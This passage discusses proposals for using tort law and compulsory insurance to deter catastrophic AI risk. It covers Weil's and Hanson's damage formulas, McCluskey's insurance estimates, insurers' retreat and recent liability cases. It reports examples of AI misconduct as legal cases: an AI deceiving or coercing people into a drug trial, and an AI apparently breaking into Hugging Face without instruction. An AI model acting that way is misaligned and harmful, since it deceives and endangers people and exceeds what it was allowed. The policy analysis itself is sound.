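Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, shares Hanson's aim but calculates the penalty differently. He would estimate the harm that a company risked but could never pay for, which he calls uninsurable, and add a share of it to the damages in cases that do reach court. Uninsurable harm includes extinction and smaller disasters that would bankrupt the company and exhaust any insurance policy.

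Weil imagines a case that could reach court, in which an AI runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people, and a few hundred of them get sick. The company's engineers evidently failed to give the AI the aims they intended, and before the accident they could not have been confident that it would fail only in this limited way.

Suppose, to use Weil's own illustrative numbers, that the odds were one in 10,000 that the AI would kill a million people and one in a million that it would wipe out humanity. At the usual $10 million a life, the first risk is worth $1 billion and the second $80 billion. The punitive damages for each victim would then be roughly

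(victim's compensation ÷ total compensation) × *E* × $81 billion.

*E* measures how far the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If *E* is 0.5 and 200 victims suffered equally, each would receive about $200 million. If *E* is zero because the accident was unrelated to that risk, they would receive only their compensation.

*E* matters because, as Weil concedes, liability might otherwise give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train its agents never to touch a customer's files but leave unchanged whatever made them willing to deceive people.

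Weil criticizes Hanson's formula as arbitrary. He thinks the eight conditions should not count equally, and that several are matters of degree, such as whether an AI is "sorta kinda self-improving." Weil says courts would need a lot of discretion to apply the formula, though Hanson meant it to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Courts would also have to decide what counts as one event. In the earlier example, a single AI accident that meets eight conditions and causes $10 million of harm brings a penalty of $2.8 billion. If lawyers can split it into two accidents that each meet four conditions and cause $5 million of harm, the total is $192 million.

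But Weil's method requires juries to estimate the probability of human extinction, and Cowen would say that nobody can do that. Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. Juries may well be biased against AI companies, however. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* reports a Pew Research survey in which 59 percent of Americans had little or no trust that companies would build AI responsibly, and warns that corporate defendants would start at a disadvantage. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks researchers to help produce credible estimates.

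Lawmakers who choose *F* in Hanson's formula are implicitly choosing a probability of extinction. With the lives of everyone on Earth valued at $80 quadrillion, a penalty of $2.8 billion for an eight-condition event is right if such an event had a one in 28 million chance of ending in extinction. If *F* were 3 instead of 2, the penalty would be $72 billion, which is right for a chance of about one in 1.1 million. Hanson's formula does have the advantage that lawmakers would choose the probability once, in public, instead of leaving it to each jury.

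American law would obstruct both plans. Weil explains that courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which rules out most accidents. The Constitution also limits the size of awards, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. In the example with $10 million of harm, Hanson's formula gives a ratio of about 8 to 1 with three conditions, which is below that threshold, and about 17 to 1 with four, which is above it. State legislatures could remove the requirement of malice, which Weil doesn't expect the courts to do on their own. He thinks a clear statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court, since companies would have had fair warning.

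### Who would sell the insurance

Bankruptcy limits how much a company can be made to pay, so a company worth $50 billion has no more reason to avoid an $80 billion award than a $50 billion one. Hanson, Weil and Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, all want compulsory insurance partly for this reason.

McCluskey at first thought foom liability was nearly a total ban on advanced AI. He later came to prefer it to a pause, because he thought whoever had to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians or committees. In 2023 he suggested that the most ambitious AI companies worldwide should carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He worried more about a reckless company that was sure its system was safe than about one that knowingly took a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. An insurer might refuse to cover the reckless company even if the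 worst outcome the insurer feared was a small war.

He also guessed how the requirement would turn out if countries agreed to it:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies find ways to train AIs that don't legally need insurance, and progress slows by one to five years | 55% |
| Companies go ahead regardless, and little changes | 20% |
| Only a few giant companies can afford the insurance | 10% |
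| The requirement delays advanced AI by a year or two and pays for more safety research | 10% |
| The requirement becomes a permanent ban | 5% |

Overall, he gave it a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he considered high given how precarious things look. He expected any liability rule to supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive.

He hoped insurers would start by asking for more than $10 billion and agree to $3 billion within about eighteen months. If a policy paid either $100 billion or nothing, a premium of $3 billion would imply a chance of payment of at most 3 percent, or about 2.2 percent after subtracting a typical markup. That would be useful evidence about AI risk, and no other market gives such an estimate. But an insurer, like the optimist in a bet on doom, never pays if everyone is dead, so the premium would reflect only disasters that people survive.

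Nobody sells such policies now. In 2024 Weil understood that the largest insurance policies of any kind covered about $10 billion. Policies specifically for AI are far smaller. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, or 1/200 of McCluskey's minimum. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said that billions of dollars of cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth," though the biggest AI companies would gladly buy it.

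Insurers have little history from which to estimate AI losses. The losses could also come all at once, because one model may cause many products to fail (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*). That makes AI harder to insure than houses, which seldom burn down at the same time. Some American states, including New York and California, also bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, so a legislature there that adopted Hanson's plan would have to change that rule as well.

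Insurance companies have mostly responded to the incidents of 2026 by limiting their exposure. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from their policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies lost cover without noticing. Her company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risk, so she benefits from the alarm. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026) also describes a retreat.

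The law firm Stewarts is less pessimistic about cyber insurance. Its *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that few insurers had adopted exclusions that would stop a victim like Hugging Face from collecting. The company whose AI did the damage is less likely to be covered. Its cyber policy may not cover attacks on others, and its policy for professional errors usually requires a wrongful act by the company itself. Hanson's plan depends on insurance for the company whose AI causes the harm.

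Some insurers are starting to encourage care, as economists would hope. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* says they are beginning to distinguish AI that people supervise from AI that acts alone, a distinction close to Hanson's condition about monitoring. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that plans to watch every AI agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor had raised $10 million, which is too little to cover a catastrophe.

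Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. American law has had a similar arrangement for nuclear power since 1957, with a limit on what operators must pay. Doing the same for AI would make insurance easier to sell, but it would weaken the incentive that Hanson and Weil want to create, because companies wouldn't pay for losses above the limit. The government could preserve some of the incentive by charging each company a premium based on its safety record, but that would require the kind of judgment about AI that these economists don't trust governments to make.

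### What courts and legislatures have done

American lawmakers had adopted nothing like these proposals by late 2026. Congress moved slowly, so people harmed by AI mostly had to rely on existing law. Under negligence, the usual standard, they must show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil thinks this is too narrow because courts don't ask whether a company should have built the system at all, just as they don't ask whether a driver who hit someone needed to make the trip. Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence in the Yale Journal on Regulation. In an earlier article, he and two co-authors saw liability law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, a view Weil (2024) disputes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

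A negligence claim in the Hugging Face case might succeed, since OpenAI admitted that it could have acted sooner on early signals. Most cases will lack such an admission, and it is hard to show that one company was careless if the whole industry takes the same inadequate precautions.

California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents companies from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (discussed in Scarcella and Merken, 2026, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*). It does not make them strictly liable, so a victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Courts have also begun to treat some AI as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but the European Union's revised product liability rules, due to apply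 from December 2026, cover software.

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke criminal law. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish 2026), by three American lawyers, examines whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act reaches a company whose AI broke in without human instruction. The act mostly punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law too, since Parliament passed the relevant statute in 1990, long before software could find and exploit weaknesses by itself. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and officials in other states told it to preserve documents.

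*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the break-in, suggests treating whatever an AI does as an act of the company that deployed it. This would simplify these cases without any formula. The law would treat OpenAI as though it had hacked Hugging Face itself. Employers are already responsible for what their employees do in the course of their work, so judges would be extending a familiar rule. Where the law depends on intent, courts would ask whether the AI intended the act, even if nobody at the company did. The rule would cover ordinary harm well, but the company would still pay only for what its AI did. It would not pay for a catastrophe it narrowly avoided, which is the danger Hanson and Weil want companies to consider.

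### Insurance against losing most jobs

Hanson has also proposed insurance against a different event, robots taking most jobs. People would pay a modest amount now, and the policy would pay them if employment fell below an agreed level. If the chance of that were 5 percent, a policy paying $500,000 would cost about $25,000, ignoring interest and the insurer's costs. This would give workers some protection without restricting AI, and governments would not have to predict whether robots will take most jobs.

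A reader of *Foom Liability* noted a problem with all insurance against strange futures, which is that the insurer might be unable to pay when the time came. One solution is to divide existing assets instead of relying on a promise. A fund could split each share it owns into two tickets, one that becomes the share if robots have taken most jobs by 2045 and another that becomes the share if they haven't. Workers would buy the first kind. The fund would always hold exactly what it owed, and the share would probably be worth a great deal if machines did most of the work. But low earners would still find it hard to save enough for a living income, and the tickets would have value only if governments continued to respect property.
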